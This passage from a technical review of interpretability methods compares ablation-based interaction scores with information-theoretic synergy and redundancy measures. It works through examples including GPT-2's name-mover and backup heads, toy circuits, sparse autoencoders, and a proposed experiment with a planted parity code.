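Testing every subset of n components takes 2ⁿ ablations, which is 1,024 for ten components, 67 million for 26, and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small. Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 subsets of ten heads with five sets of prompts in about 21 minutes on one ordinary processor, or about a quarter of a second per subset for each set of prompts. At that speed, testing all subsets of 26 heads would take more than six months with a single set of prompts.

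Limiting the order makes the search much faster. Testing all 487,344 triples of heads in GPT-2 small would take about a day and a half at the same speed. But a layer of 4,096 neurons has 11.4 billion triples, and testing them would take nearly 90 years, compared with a little over three hours for the recorded-activation search described earlier.

Another approach assumes that only a few interactions matter. If most Möbius terms are zero, a researcher can test a limited number of subsets and solve for the nonzero terms. SPEX, which Kang and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this using techniques from signal processing and error-correcting codes. It can handle about 1,000 input features, such as the words of a prompt, but needs tens of thousands of model runs. Its 2025 successor, ProxySPEX, assumes that an interaction among many components usually comes with interactions among fewer of them.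 It fits decision trees to the results of random removals and extracts the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many runs. ProxySPEX has also been applied to attention heads.

Measuring all four terms of Δ(C) under the same conditions can also make sampling more efficient for pairs, because much of the shared variation cancels. When Aghilar and colleagues did this, the variance of their estimates for pairs of heads fell by a median factor of 886, but their estimates on three-way XOR became slightly noisier.

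### Ten heads in GPT-2

The ten heads come from a circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped in 2023. It performs the task from the first section, which is to continue a sentence about Mary and John with "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "John" is repeated, with help from previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads then steer the later name-mover heads away from "John", so that the name-movers copy "Mary" to the output. The usual measure of performance is the margin, the model's score (logit) for the right name minus its score for the wrong one.

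Aghilar and colleagues chose three name-mover heads, four S-inhibition heads and one head of each other type, and left the model's other 134 heads in place. They removed a head by replacing its activations with their average on sentences with three different names. Each set of prompts contained 30 sentences.

For each head, they computed the gain in margin from restoring it in each of the 512 possible contexts of other heads. They then defined

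- uniqueness as the smallest gain;
- redundancy as the gain from restoring the head alone, minus the smallest gain;
- synergy as the largest gain, minus the gain from restoring the head alone.

The names come from PID, but these quantities are differences in performance, not amounts of information. The table gives the gains themselves for six of the heads.

| Head | Role | Restored alone | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
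|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name-mover | −0.05 | −0.27 | 0.53 |
| 10.0 | Name-mover | −0.24 | −0.25 | 0.78 |
| 9.6 | Name-mover | 0.15 | −1.21 | 0.19 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.02 | −0.04 | 0.44 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.51 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.82 |

Single-head patching shows almost no effect for heads 9.9 and 4.11, as the researchers report. They say the same of head 10.0, but its effect is quite visible, since restoring it alone lowers the margin by 0.24.

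For a pair of heads, they defined synergy as the largest positive value of Δ(C) over the 256 contexts, and redundancy as the size of the most negative value. Synergy was strongest between the induction head and the four S-inhibition heads, averaging 0.383 over the four pairs, with an average redundancy of 0.003. The paper's appendix names heads 5.5 and 7.3 as the strongest single pair, with a difference of 0.193 between synergy and redundancy. This contradicts the averages, which imply that at least one of the four pairs has a difference of 0.38 or more.

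The duplicate-token and induction heads showed the opposite pattern, with no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226. This makes sense if both can signal that a name is repeated.

The results for heads with the same role are less clear. Synergy exceeded redundancy among both the name-movers (0.272 against 0.165) and the S-inhibition heads (0.200 against 0.039), although the researchers had predicted mainly redundancy and report that the prediction held. In a second analysis with 26 heads, redundancy was slightly higher in both groups. Whether heads are labelled synergistic or redundant therefore depends on which other heads the experiment can remove. The label also depends on a single extreme context, so a pair that interacts strongly in one context out of 256 scores the same as a pair that interacts strongly in all of them.

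### Why a main name-mover scored near zero

Head 9.9 is one of the circuit's main name-movers, so a score of −0.05 is unexpected. The explanation is probably that Aghilar and colleagues start with all ten heads removed and restore one, rather than removing one head from an intact model. They nevertheless equate the score for a head restored alone with its activation-patching score.

When all four S-inhibition heads are ablated, head 9.9 has little information about which name to avoid, so this name-mover may copy the wrong name even when it is working. This resembles an AND pair, in which restoring only one member has no effect. Comparing the gain from restoring 9.9 with and without the S-inhibition heads could test this explanation. The full set of 1,024 measurements allows that comparison, but the paper does not report it.

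Removing head 9.9 from the intact model would probably understate its importance too, but for a different reason. *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that the three main name-movers in the same circuit together contribute 2.52 directly to the margin. Removing them one at a time reduced the margin by only 0.30 in total, because other heads compensate.

The 26-head analysis fits this account. It added six backup name-movers to the group, so some contexts lacked them, and the largest gain from restoring head 9.9 rose from 0.53 to 2.04. But it also added ten other heads, so the backups may not explain the whole increase.

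It remains unclear why restoring head 9.6 lowered the margin by 1.21 in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues attribute the drop to a backup role, but their table lists the head as an ordinary name-mover.

### Main heads and their backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the three main name-movers and eight known backups, setting their outputs to zero. The intact model had a margin of 2.57.

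| Heads removed | Sum of the single-head losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three main name-movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Neither group shows much interaction by itself. Removing the groups separately causes losses of 0.28 and 0.30, which add up to 0.58, but removing both together causes a loss of 1.30. The extra 0.72 must come from interactions between main heads and backups. For random sets of eleven heads, the paper reports that the losses were approximately additive but doesn't give the figures.

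Removing the main heads raised the backups' direct contribution to the margin from 0.57 to 1.68, and the margin fell only to 2.29. Holding the backups at their outputs from before the removal lowered the margin by a further 0.57. This is good evidence that the backups partly compensate for the loss of the main heads.

The method the paper is named after searches for such backups. It measures the effect of removing each candidate head from the intact model, then removes the main heads and measures each candidate's effect again. It ranks the candidates by how much their effect has grown. The paper proves that the change in a candidate's effect equals the sum of all its interactions, of every order, with the main heads. With 141 candidates, the method takes 284 evaluations instead of a separate test for every combination.

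The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ranking by single removals and 67% for the best gradient score from the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that had a similar effect on the output, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the main heads and not just on the amount of damage. Only four of the eight top-ranked heads were known backups, though some of the other four may be backups that nobody had identified.

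Ordinary attribution works nearly as well if it makes the same comparison, taking gradient scores before and after removing the main heads. Ranking by the difference also achieved 94%. Ordinary attribution therefore needed scores from the second state of the network, rather than a special measure of interaction.

The method requires the researcher to know the main heads already. It would also fail on a perfect three-way backup if the researcher supplied only one of the three neurons, because each of the other two could still make up for the loss of the other. This seems to be less of a problem with real backups, since the method still achieved 94% when the researcher supplied only one of the three main heads.

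### The same structure with opposite signs

When components have a joint effect larger than the sum of their individual effects, *Conditional Co-Ablation* interprets this as redundancy, while Aghilar and colleagues call it synergy. Both are right, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* measures the loss from removing components, while Aghilar and colleagues measure the gain from restoring them.

In an AND pair, removing either component alone causes a loss of 1, and removing both also causes a loss of 1, so the removal interaction is 1 − 2 = −1. Restoring either component alone gains 0, and restoring both gains 1, so the restoration interaction is 1 − 0 = +1. An OR pair has the opposite signs. The table extends the comparison to larger circuits and to an adder, whose output is the sum of its inputs.

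| Circuit | Pair, removal | Pair, restoration | Triple, removal | Triple, restoration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | +1 | – | – |
| OR | +1 | −1 | – | – |
| Adder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three-way backup | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Three-neuron parity | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

For any pair, the removal interaction is −Δ(C), where C contains all the other components. The restoration interaction is Δ(∅), with all the others missing. In a two-neuron circuit, both contexts are empty, so the two interactions differ only in sign. In a larger circuit the contexts also differ, which is why a pair from the three-way backup scores 0 for removal and −1 for restoration.

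The sign does not reverse for the triples in the table. The backup and parity both score above zero in either direction, so a researcher cannot tell them apart at order three by whether the effect is "above the sum", even if the direction is stated.

A result is easier to interpret if it is described in terms of whether the components need each other or can replace each other, because the words "synergy" and "redundancy" can easily mislead. When two components need each other, removing both causes a smaller loss than the sum of their separate losses, and adding both gives a larger gain than the sum of their separate gains. When either can replace the other, the loss is larger than the sum and the gain is smaller. Pairs of this second kind are OR pairs, yet the formula printed in *Hedonic Neurons* classifies them as synergistic.

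The order of an interaction also depends on whether the researcher removes or restores components. A ten-way backup has a single nonzero term under removal, at order ten, but 1,023 nonzero terms under restoration. For a ten-way AND circuit, the reverse is true. A finding that few interactions matter can therefore depend on this choice.

### Networks running on unfamiliar activations

In all these measurements, ablation may produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use, and the network's behaviour under them may reveal little about how it normally works. This problem grows with the number of ablated components. Only one of the 1,024 versions of GPT-2 that Aghilar and colleagues tested was the normal, unablated model.

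They reply that they want to measure performance under the intervention, so unusual behaviour is part of the answer and not an error. This shows that the number is well defined, but not that it explains the intact network. Shreyas, Kembhavi and Moharir (2026), who ablate medical language models in *Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, are more cautious. They note that average activations can be unnatural too, and limit their conclusions to the intervention they used.

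Their results on the MedGemma model show why this caution matters. They evened out the sizes of each selected neuron's outgoing weights while keeping the signs and the total size. On average, this raised the margin on medical research questions that the model already answered correctly, as if the neurons had been interfering. But replacing the whole set's activations with their averages did not improve accuracy on those questions (−0.4 percentage points). The two tests differ in both the intervention and the measure, so neither result refutes the other.

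Resampling replaces a component's activation with its activation on another input. This avoids values that never occur, but it can still create combinations that never occur. For example, if two heads always agree, resampling them independently can make them disagree. Using the same replacement input for both preserves their agreement with each other, but not with the parts of the network that still process the original input.

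The choice of replacement values also affects the scores. On three small artificial tasks, Aghilar and colleagues compared uniformly random replacements with values resampled from the data. Redundancy and synergy each changed by about 0.1 on average, and by nearly 0.2 on one task. For comparison, each of the three inputs to XOR has a synergy of 0.5 in their theory.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* reduced the main heads' outputs by 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, and the backups' outputs grew by 4%, 8%, 11% and 15% respectively. Backup behaviour therefore occurs even when the main heads are only mildly disturbed.

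Transformers rescale their internal signals, so removing some heads can amplify the remaining heads even if they have not responded to the ablation. The paper tested for this by fixing the scaling at its original values. The backup heads kept about 81% of the growth in their effects, and the method separated them from other heads even better than before.

Retraining a model on the remaining components is the most thorough way to make them familiar to it. The decomposition that Aghilar and colleagues adapted from Ontivero-Ortega and colleagues (2025) trains a new model for each subset of inputs. Each model runs only on the kind of data it was trained on, but the result shows what a new model could learn rather than what the existing one uses. For example, if two identical neurons feed an AND gate, a retrained model could compute the same output from one of them. The pair would look redundant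 after retraining, even though ablation shows that the existing network needs both.

### What ablation interactions measure that correlations do not

Statistical synergy depends on how activations vary together in the data, while an ablation interaction for a single input depends on the network, that input and the replacement values. In the additive readout from the earlier sections, changing the correlation between the neurons could reverse the sign of O-information, but the ablation interaction is zero whatever the correlation.

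Even for a circuit this simple, the measured interaction depends on the replacement values as well as on the network and input. If the output is the product of two neurons that both have an activation of 1, replacing ablated activations with zero gives an interaction of 1. Replacing them with an average activation of 0.5 gives an output of 0.25 with both neurons ablated, 0.5 with either one ablated, and 1 with neither ablated, so the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25.

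Correlations between activations can still affect the measured interaction if the experimenter scores squared error instead of the raw output. Suppose a network correctly adds two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With both activations set to zero, the average error is 2 + 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation. With one restored it is 1, and with both restored it is 0. The restoration interaction, measured as the reduction in error, is therefore −2ρ. A positive correlation makes the pair look redundant, although the network only adds them. Scoring the raw output avoids this problem.

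Ablation can also miss redundancy that is present in the data. Aghilar and colleagues trained networks on artificial data with known structure and compared their ablation scores with the correct values. The correlation was 0.98 for uniqueness and 0.91 for pairwise synergy, but only 0.26 for pairwise redundancy. One possible reason is that a network can learn to use only one of two redundant inputs. Ablation would then show no redundancy in the network, even though the data contain it.

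Information measures can distinguish circuits that ablation cannot, such as parity and the relay. A three-way AND circuit has the same pattern of signs under ablation as these two. However, each neuron carries none of the information about the answer in parity, some of it in the AND circuit, and all of it in the relay.

Recordings alone also identified GPT-2's backup heads almost as well overall as ablation did. *Conditional Co-Ablation* ranked heads by how strongly the lengths of their outputs correlated with those of the main name-movers in the intact model. This pairwise measure ranked backups above other heads 93% of the time, compared with 94% for ablation. It did well partly because it favoured late layers, where all eight backups are. Among heads in those layers, it ranked backups above the others 78% of the time, compared with 91% for ablation.

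The correlated heads were also a poor substitute for the known backups. The researchers removed the main heads together with the top eight heads from each ranking, and compared the resulting margin with the margin after removing the known backups. The average difference was 1.79 for the correlation ranking, 0.99 for the ablation ranking and 1.24 for random heads, so even the ablation ranking reproduced the backups' effect only roughly.

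## When a synergy score supports an explanation of what neurons encode

Suppose someone explains three neurons in a language model by saying that they jointly encode whether a noun is plural. This explanation makes three claims:

- the three activations together carry information about plurality that no one or two of them carry;
- the rest of the network uses this information;
- "plural" is the right description of it, rather than some other property that usually accompanies plural nouns, such as a final "s".

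A synergy score is evidence only that the group of neurons carries joint information. Researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses this information. To show that a description of what the neurons encode is correct, they also need to test inputs for which competing descriptions lead to different predictions.

### A ladder of evidence

Riedl and Rosas rank claims about synergy at five levels: detection, localization, causal identification, control and prediction. For the three neurons, detection would require a synergy score well beyond chance, and localization would require showing that the score comes from these neurons in particular. Causal identification requires an intervention on the group that changes how the model treats nouns. Control means an experimenter can set the group's state to get a chosen result, such as a plural verb after a singular noun. Prediction means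 using the explanation to correctly forecast the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet.

They place the synergistic-core study of language models on the first four rungs because of its ablation and fine-tuning experiments. For prediction, they list only conjectures. One is that grokking is a change from redundancy to synergy. They would count this as confirmed if the O-information of the hidden neurons turned from positive to negative just as accuracy on new examples jumps. They cite the grokking study by Clauw and colleagues as partial support, but in that study synergy fell and redundancy rose as the network began to generalise. O-information also rose in the clothing model of Pomarico and colleagues. Neither study tests the conjecture exactly, since the first reported only the most extreme groups and the second examined output scores. Still, the results so far lean against the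 conjecture.

None of the rungs concerns meaning. A researcher could improve a model's mathematics by training a set of heads without being able to name anything the heads encode. To support the label "plural", the researcher would need to test nouns such as "sheep" in a plural sentence, which has no final "s", and "bus", which ends in "s" but is singular. The researcher should use the explanation to predict the joint state of the three neurons for such words before anyone records it.

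One definition of synergy could help researchers describe what a group of neurons encodes, because it produces a signal as well as a number. Riedl and Rosas set out an algorithm that looks for a signal computed from the whole group. The signal must carry as much information as possible about the target while revealing nothing about any single neuron. For the AND pair from the toy circuits, the signal is whether the two neurons agree, and it carries 0.31 bits about the output. A researcher could check whether such a signal matches a property of the input. The computation grows exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method suits only small groups.

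### Synergy without a group mechanism

A sound synergy score for a group does not show that three or more of its members interact jointly, because pairwise interactions can also produce synergy. The three magnetic spins in the earlier example from Pérez-Reche interact only in pairs, yet their O-information was −0.17 bits. Physicists call such a system frustrated, because no arrangement of the spins can satisfy all the pairwise interactions at once. Each pair of spins shares 0.08 bits, and the three pairs together account for 0.25 of the 0.42 bits of total correlation. The remaining 0.17 bits are the synergy.

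Three neurons can produce the same pattern without acting on one another. Let a, b and c be independent inputs with the same continuous distribution. One neuron is on when a > b, the second when b > c, and the third when c > a. They can't all be on, because a would then be greater than itself, and they can't all be off for the same reason. Each of the other six combinations of on and off corresponds to one ordering of the inputs, so all six are equally likely and O-information is again −0.17 bits, even though each neuron only compares two numbers. Neurons within one layer of an ordinary feed-forward network have no connections to one another, so any dependence among them must come from their inputs.

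Pérez-Reche therefore separates the mechanism that governs a system from the behaviour it produces. Fitting a pairwise model to the spins would reveal the difference, because such a model reproduces their distribution exactly. But a distribution that no pairwise model can reproduce does not prove a group mechanism either, because rules that couple elements only in pairs can produce such a distribution outside equilibrium, and so can a hidden influence on variables that do not interact. However, Pérez-Reche reports a proof that a shared hidden Gaussian influence can create only redundancy if its coupling never changes.

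Strong synergy may still be a useful clue. In simulations that Pérez-Reche attributes to Robiglio and colleagues, real group interactions gave more synergy over time than sets of pairwise links did. However, the difference appeared only in part of the parameter range, and collective ordering could hide it. To infer a mechanism from the size of a score, a researcher would first have to calibrate the score on a similar system with known interactions. Pérez-Reche concludes that observation cannot single out a mechanism without interventions, sufficiently detailed dynamics, or further assumptions about the mechanism's structure.

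### Computation and communication

*Translating Measures onto Mechanisms* (Rebbin, Down and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to connect these measures to brain function. It proposes that synergy reflects computation, in which many inputs jointly determine a result, and that redundancy reflects communication, in which one part broadcasts its state to others.

Two systems of seven on/off variables illustrate this. In one, XOR gates combine the inputs level by level, so flipping any input flips the final output. In the other, every variable copies the same bit. The XOR system can be in 64 of the 128 possible joint states and has an O-information of −5 bits, while the copying system can be in only two and has +5 bits. Studies of brain organoids (small clumps of neural tissue grown in a laboratory) provide some biological support for the proposal. They found more synergy where the input neurons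 were connected to one another and less where the target neuron sent feedback to the input neurons.

The proposal is an unreliable guide to individual circuits. The additive readout from the earlier sections had synergy even though it only summed its inputs, while one of the two small ReLU networks that compute XOR had no synergy between its hidden neurons, because one of those neurons encoded the output by itself. Rebbin and colleagues also say that synergy in artificial networks rises with depth and training time. The digit classifiers of Ehrlich and colleagues showed nearly the opposite, since in later layers and later in training an observer needed to look at fewer neurons at a time to get information about the digit.

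Their cautions are more useful here than their proposal. They warn against treating properties of a statistical model as properties of the system, note that undersampling can produce false synergy, and consider intervention indispensable for separating mechanism from measurement bias. The scale of measurement can also reverse a result. In fine-probe recordings from monkeys, synergy was stronger within columns of visual cortex than between them, which suggests that it declines with distance, but in brain scans of much larger regions it increased with distance.

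The synergy score also depends on which variable is the target. In the AND pair, minimum mutual information gives 0.50 bits of synergy about the output. Rebbin and colleagues report 0.19 bits for the same gate when one input is the target and the other input and the output are the sources.

### The choice of axes

Synergy also depends on which quantities count as the parts. Let A and B be independent features of the input, each normally distributed with variance 1. Two neurons hold mixtures of them:

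X₁ = (A + B)/√2

X₂ = (A − B)/√2

The target Y is A plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1, so its variance is 2. Knowing either neuron reduces the variance to 1.5, so each neuron carries ½ log₂(2/1.5) = 0.21 bits about Y. Knowing both reveals A, which reduces the variance to 1, so together they carry ½ log₂ 2 = 0.50 bits. Under the minimum mutual information measure, redundancy is 0.21 bits and synergy is 0.50 − 0.21 = 0.29 bits.

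The same activations have no synergy when measured along A and B instead, because A carries all 0.50 bits and B carries none. The only change is a 45-degree rotation, and rotating by half as much would give 0.10 bits of synergy. A linear probe finds A by giving the two neurons equal weights.

For XOR, a rotation can turn synergy into redundancy. If the two neurons of an XOR pair take the values +1 and −1, the target is their product and O-information is −1 bit. Suppose we instead measure the sum and the difference of the neurons. When the neurons agree, the sum is +2 or −2 and the difference is 0. When they disagree, the sum is 0 and the difference is +2 or −2. Either measurement alone determines the target, so O-information is now +1 bit. A linear probe still fails, because sums of +2 and −2 correspond to one target value and 0, which lies between them, corresponds to the other.

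Using neurons as the parts is reasonable because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes those axes special in the network. But the next layer computes weighted sums of neuron activations, and each weighted sum corresponds to a direction in activation space. Riedl and Rosas acknowledge that theory does not determine the choice of parts, and they ask researchers to report at least one alternative. The directions that linear probes find would be a good alternative here.

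The result can also depend on the resolution of the target. In *A Synergistic Perspective on Information Flow and Encoding*, Venkatesh, Cheng and Grover simulated grid cells, which fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced locations. Groups of these cells carried unique information about the animal's exact location but synergistic information about its rough location.

A smaller example shows how this can happen. Six positions are numbered from 0 to 5. One group of cells signals whether the number is odd, and another signals its remainder after division by 3. The groups carry 1 bit and 1.58 bits about the exact position, which add up to the full 2.58 bits, and there is no synergy under Bertschinger's definition. The same responses give a different result when the question is whether the position is in the first or second half. The odd/even signal then carries 0.08 bits and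 the remainder carries nothing, but together they carry 1 bit, so any definition without negative parts must count 0.92 bits as synergy.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Directions also matter because a network may have more features to represent than it has neurons. According to the superposition hypothesis, such a network represents features as directions that involve several neurons and are not at right angles to one another. A single neuron then takes part in many features, so it may respond to both cars and cats.

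A sparse autoencoder is a common tool for finding such directions. This second network turns a layer's activations into a longer list of features, then rebuilds the activations by adding up one direction for each active feature. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but penalizes using many features at once. If training succeeds, each feature may correspond to something a person can recognize, even when no neuron does.

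Under superposition, synergy among neurons would be unsurprising. An observer may need several neurons to identify a feature, as with A above, but a linear direction is enough to read it. A more informative measure would be the information that the group still provides about the target when the output of the best linear probe is already known:

I(X₁,…,Xₙ; Y | probe output).

The remainder after this subtraction is the part of a synergy claim that linear methods cannot explain. It is 0 for the rotated pair, because the probe recovers A, and the full 1 bit for a parity triple, because a linear probe recovers nothing.

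An ordinary nonlinear probe could also detect the remainder if it were flexible enough, because the information is present in the activations. Synergy measures might then help find which neurons are involved, but one can also do this by training nonlinear probes on different subsets of the neurons and comparing their accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder might even make a parity code linear. Three neurons that each take the value +1 or −1 have eight joint states. If the autoencoder learned a separate feature for each state, the target would be +1 exactly when one of four features was active, and a linear probe on the features could read it. It is unclear whether training would find this solution in a layer with thousands of other neurons.

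### Features that several neurons compute together

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for joint codes in the weights rather than the activations. They trained small networks, most with a single hidden layer, on logical formulas such as "x₃ and x₆, or x₂ and x₄". They hypothesize that the network assigns each feature a code, a set of several neurons. To compute "x₃ and x₆", every neuron in the code calculates ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1), which is positive only if both inputs are on. Codes share neurons, so individual neurons are hard to interpret, but the feature remains readable as long as the codes overlap little.

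Adler and colleagues extracted the codes and logic of some networks completely by sorting weights into positive, negative and zero, without recording any activations. When the formulas became too large for the codes to fit, accuracy broke down. These results are strong evidence about both use and meaning, because the weights show how the network computes a feature and the inputs already have names. Adler and colleagues contrast their method with sparse autoencoders, which can show that one feature influences another on a given input but not the function that connects them. However, networks with known logical inputs are far simpler than language models.

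A search for synergy could easily miss codes of this kind. Suppose that feature F activates two neurons, a second feature also activates the first neuron, and a third feature also activates the second neuron. Each feature is present in 5% of inputs, independently of the others. Either neuron alone carries 0.19 bits about F, and the two together carry 0.27 bits. O-information is therefore +0.11 bits, which means that redundancy dominates even though the two neurons compute F together. A linear probe that adds the two activations would detect F almost without error.

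Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, tested whether pairs of neurons are easier to interpret than single ones. They took the five images that activate a neuron or direction most and averaged the similarity of these images, as judged by another image network. A high score means that the images look alike, so a person could probably name what they share. The similarity measure agreed fairly well with human judgements for early layers of a network. They then scored all pairs in a layer of 256 neurons, which makes 32,640 pairs, with

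synergy = score of the summed activations − higher of the two single scores.

Most pairs scored below zero, so adding the neurons made them harder to interpret, but a good fraction scored above zero. Pairs with correlated activations scored slightly higher. Neurons that were already easy to interpret had the least to gain. The same pattern appeared in recordings from 449 sites in monkey visual cortex.

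This score is evidence about whether a person could describe a direction. Despite its name, it does not measure information, and it is not evidence about whether the network uses the direction. With so many pairs, some sums would pick out similar images by chance, so the best pairs need checking on new images. The score is also computed only for the sum of each pair. For the rotated neurons above, X₁ + X₂ recovers A, but the score would miss B, which requires X₁ − X₂.

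Klindt and colleagues also searched for directions that involve many neurons. Grouping similar activation patterns into clusters gave more interpretable directions than single neurons or a sparse autoencoder did. But in untrained networks, clusters were also more interpretable than single neurons. Part of the advantage may therefore come from the images or the network's architecture, and an interpretable direction is not necessarily something the network has learned.

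### When a message seems to disappear

The best argument for measuring synergy comes from tracking information through a circuit. Venkatesh and colleagues simulated a small circuit of spiking neurons that carries a one-bit message, M. The first node combines M with a random bit, Z, using XOR, and the second passes on Z. The third applies XOR to their outputs and recovers M.

About 14 milliseconds into the simulation, the first and second nodes each carry 0 bits about M. About 10 milliseconds later, the third node carries the full bit. Someone who measured the nodes separately would conclude that the message had vanished and then reappeared, although there was no other route for it to take. The conditional information correctly shows that the message was still present, because the first node carries 1 bit about M given the second node's state.

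Ablation would show that both nodes are necessary, but it would show the same for two nodes in a relay. The information measure also shows that the message exists at that moment only in the combination of the two nodes. As a side effect, the second node also carries 1 bit about M given the first, although it only transmits noise. Venkatesh and colleagues do not think this is always undesirable, and mention pruning methods that can usually remove such connections.

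A linear probe would fail on this circuit even if it read both nodes. If the first node added M and Z instead of applying XOR, and Z were much stronger than M, measuring either node alone would still reveal almost nothing about the message, but a linear probe could recover it by subtracting one node from the other. The XOR circuit therefore demonstrates a need for methods that are both joint and nonlinear.

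We don't know how often trained networks contain such codes. Riedl and Rosas argue that synergistic targets are hard to learn through training, because no single weight gets a useful learning signal until several weights are already coordinated. For the same reason, a nonlinear probe that reads thousands of neurons may fail to learn an existing parity code, and a direct search for synergy could then do better. But this difficulty may also mean that networks rarely form such codes.

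### Planting a known code

A test with a known answer could settle whether the measures detect anything that probes miss. An experimenter assigns a random target, Y = +1 or −1, to each input of a trained network and chooses three neurons in a layer of 4,096. For each input, the experimenter gives two of the neurons random signs, s₁ and s₂, and gives the third the sign s₃ = Y × s₁ × s₂. The three neurons then form a parity triple, because the product of their signs is always Y. In a ReLU layer, high and low activations can stand for the two signs. The experimenter then retrains the later layers on a task that requires Y, which those layers can get only from these three neurons.

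A second team receives the recordings and a list of possible targets, but not the location or type of the code. It searches one part of the data for groups of neurons and checks the best groups on another part. It also trains a linear probe and a nonlinear probe on the whole layer, with the same number of inputs and the same computing time.

A perfect parity code would be too easy to find for a team that guessed what to look for. With 40 inputs and one possible target, there is only about a 2% chance that any of the 11.4 billion triples matches the target, or its opposite, on every input by accident. A fairer test would add noise. With enough noise that the product of the signs agrees with Y on only 60% of inputs, the triple carries 0.03 bits, and a search over products would need roughly 1,500 inputs to find it reliably. The experimenter should also plant other codes, such as one that depends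 on graded activations, so that searching for products alone is not enough.

The synergy score adds little if the nonlinear probe predicts Y and identifies the same three neurons with no more data. If the probe predicts Y but nobody can work out which neurons it relies on, the score is useful for identifying them. The case for the measures would be strongest if they found the three neurons while the nonlinear probe predicted Y no better than chance.

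The team must then show that the network uses the code. It can replace all three neurons' states at once with their states on another input, chosen at random from those with the opposite Y. This flips the product of the three states, but each neuron is still +1 half of the time and each pair still takes its four combinations equally often. As a control, the team makes the same swap between inputs with the same Y, which changes many individual activations but should not change the network's answer.

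Two decoys would make the test more demanding. One is a parity triple whose outgoing weights are zero, so it has no effect on the later layers. The other is a set of three neurons that each hold a copy of Y, with the later layers using the majority value. The table gives the results expected without noise.

| Planted group | O-information with Y | Accuracy of a linear probe on the group | Swapping in a state with the opposite Y | Fixing one neuron at +1 |
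|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity triple in use | −2 bits | 50% | Answer reverses | Half of the answers become wrong |
| Parity triple that later layers ignore | −2 bits | 50% | No effect | No effect |
| Three copies of Y | +2 bits | 100% | Answer reverses | No effect |

The synergy score and the swap together identify all three groups. The score alone cannot distinguish the two parity triples, and the swap alone cannot distinguish the parity triple in use from the copies. To support the description as well, the team must pick Y from the list of targets, and the swap must change the network's answer about Y but none of its other answers.

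Researchers could then run the same procedure, with the same settings, on a trained layer without a planted code. A null result would be informative because the tests with planted codes would have shown how weak a code the procedure can detect.
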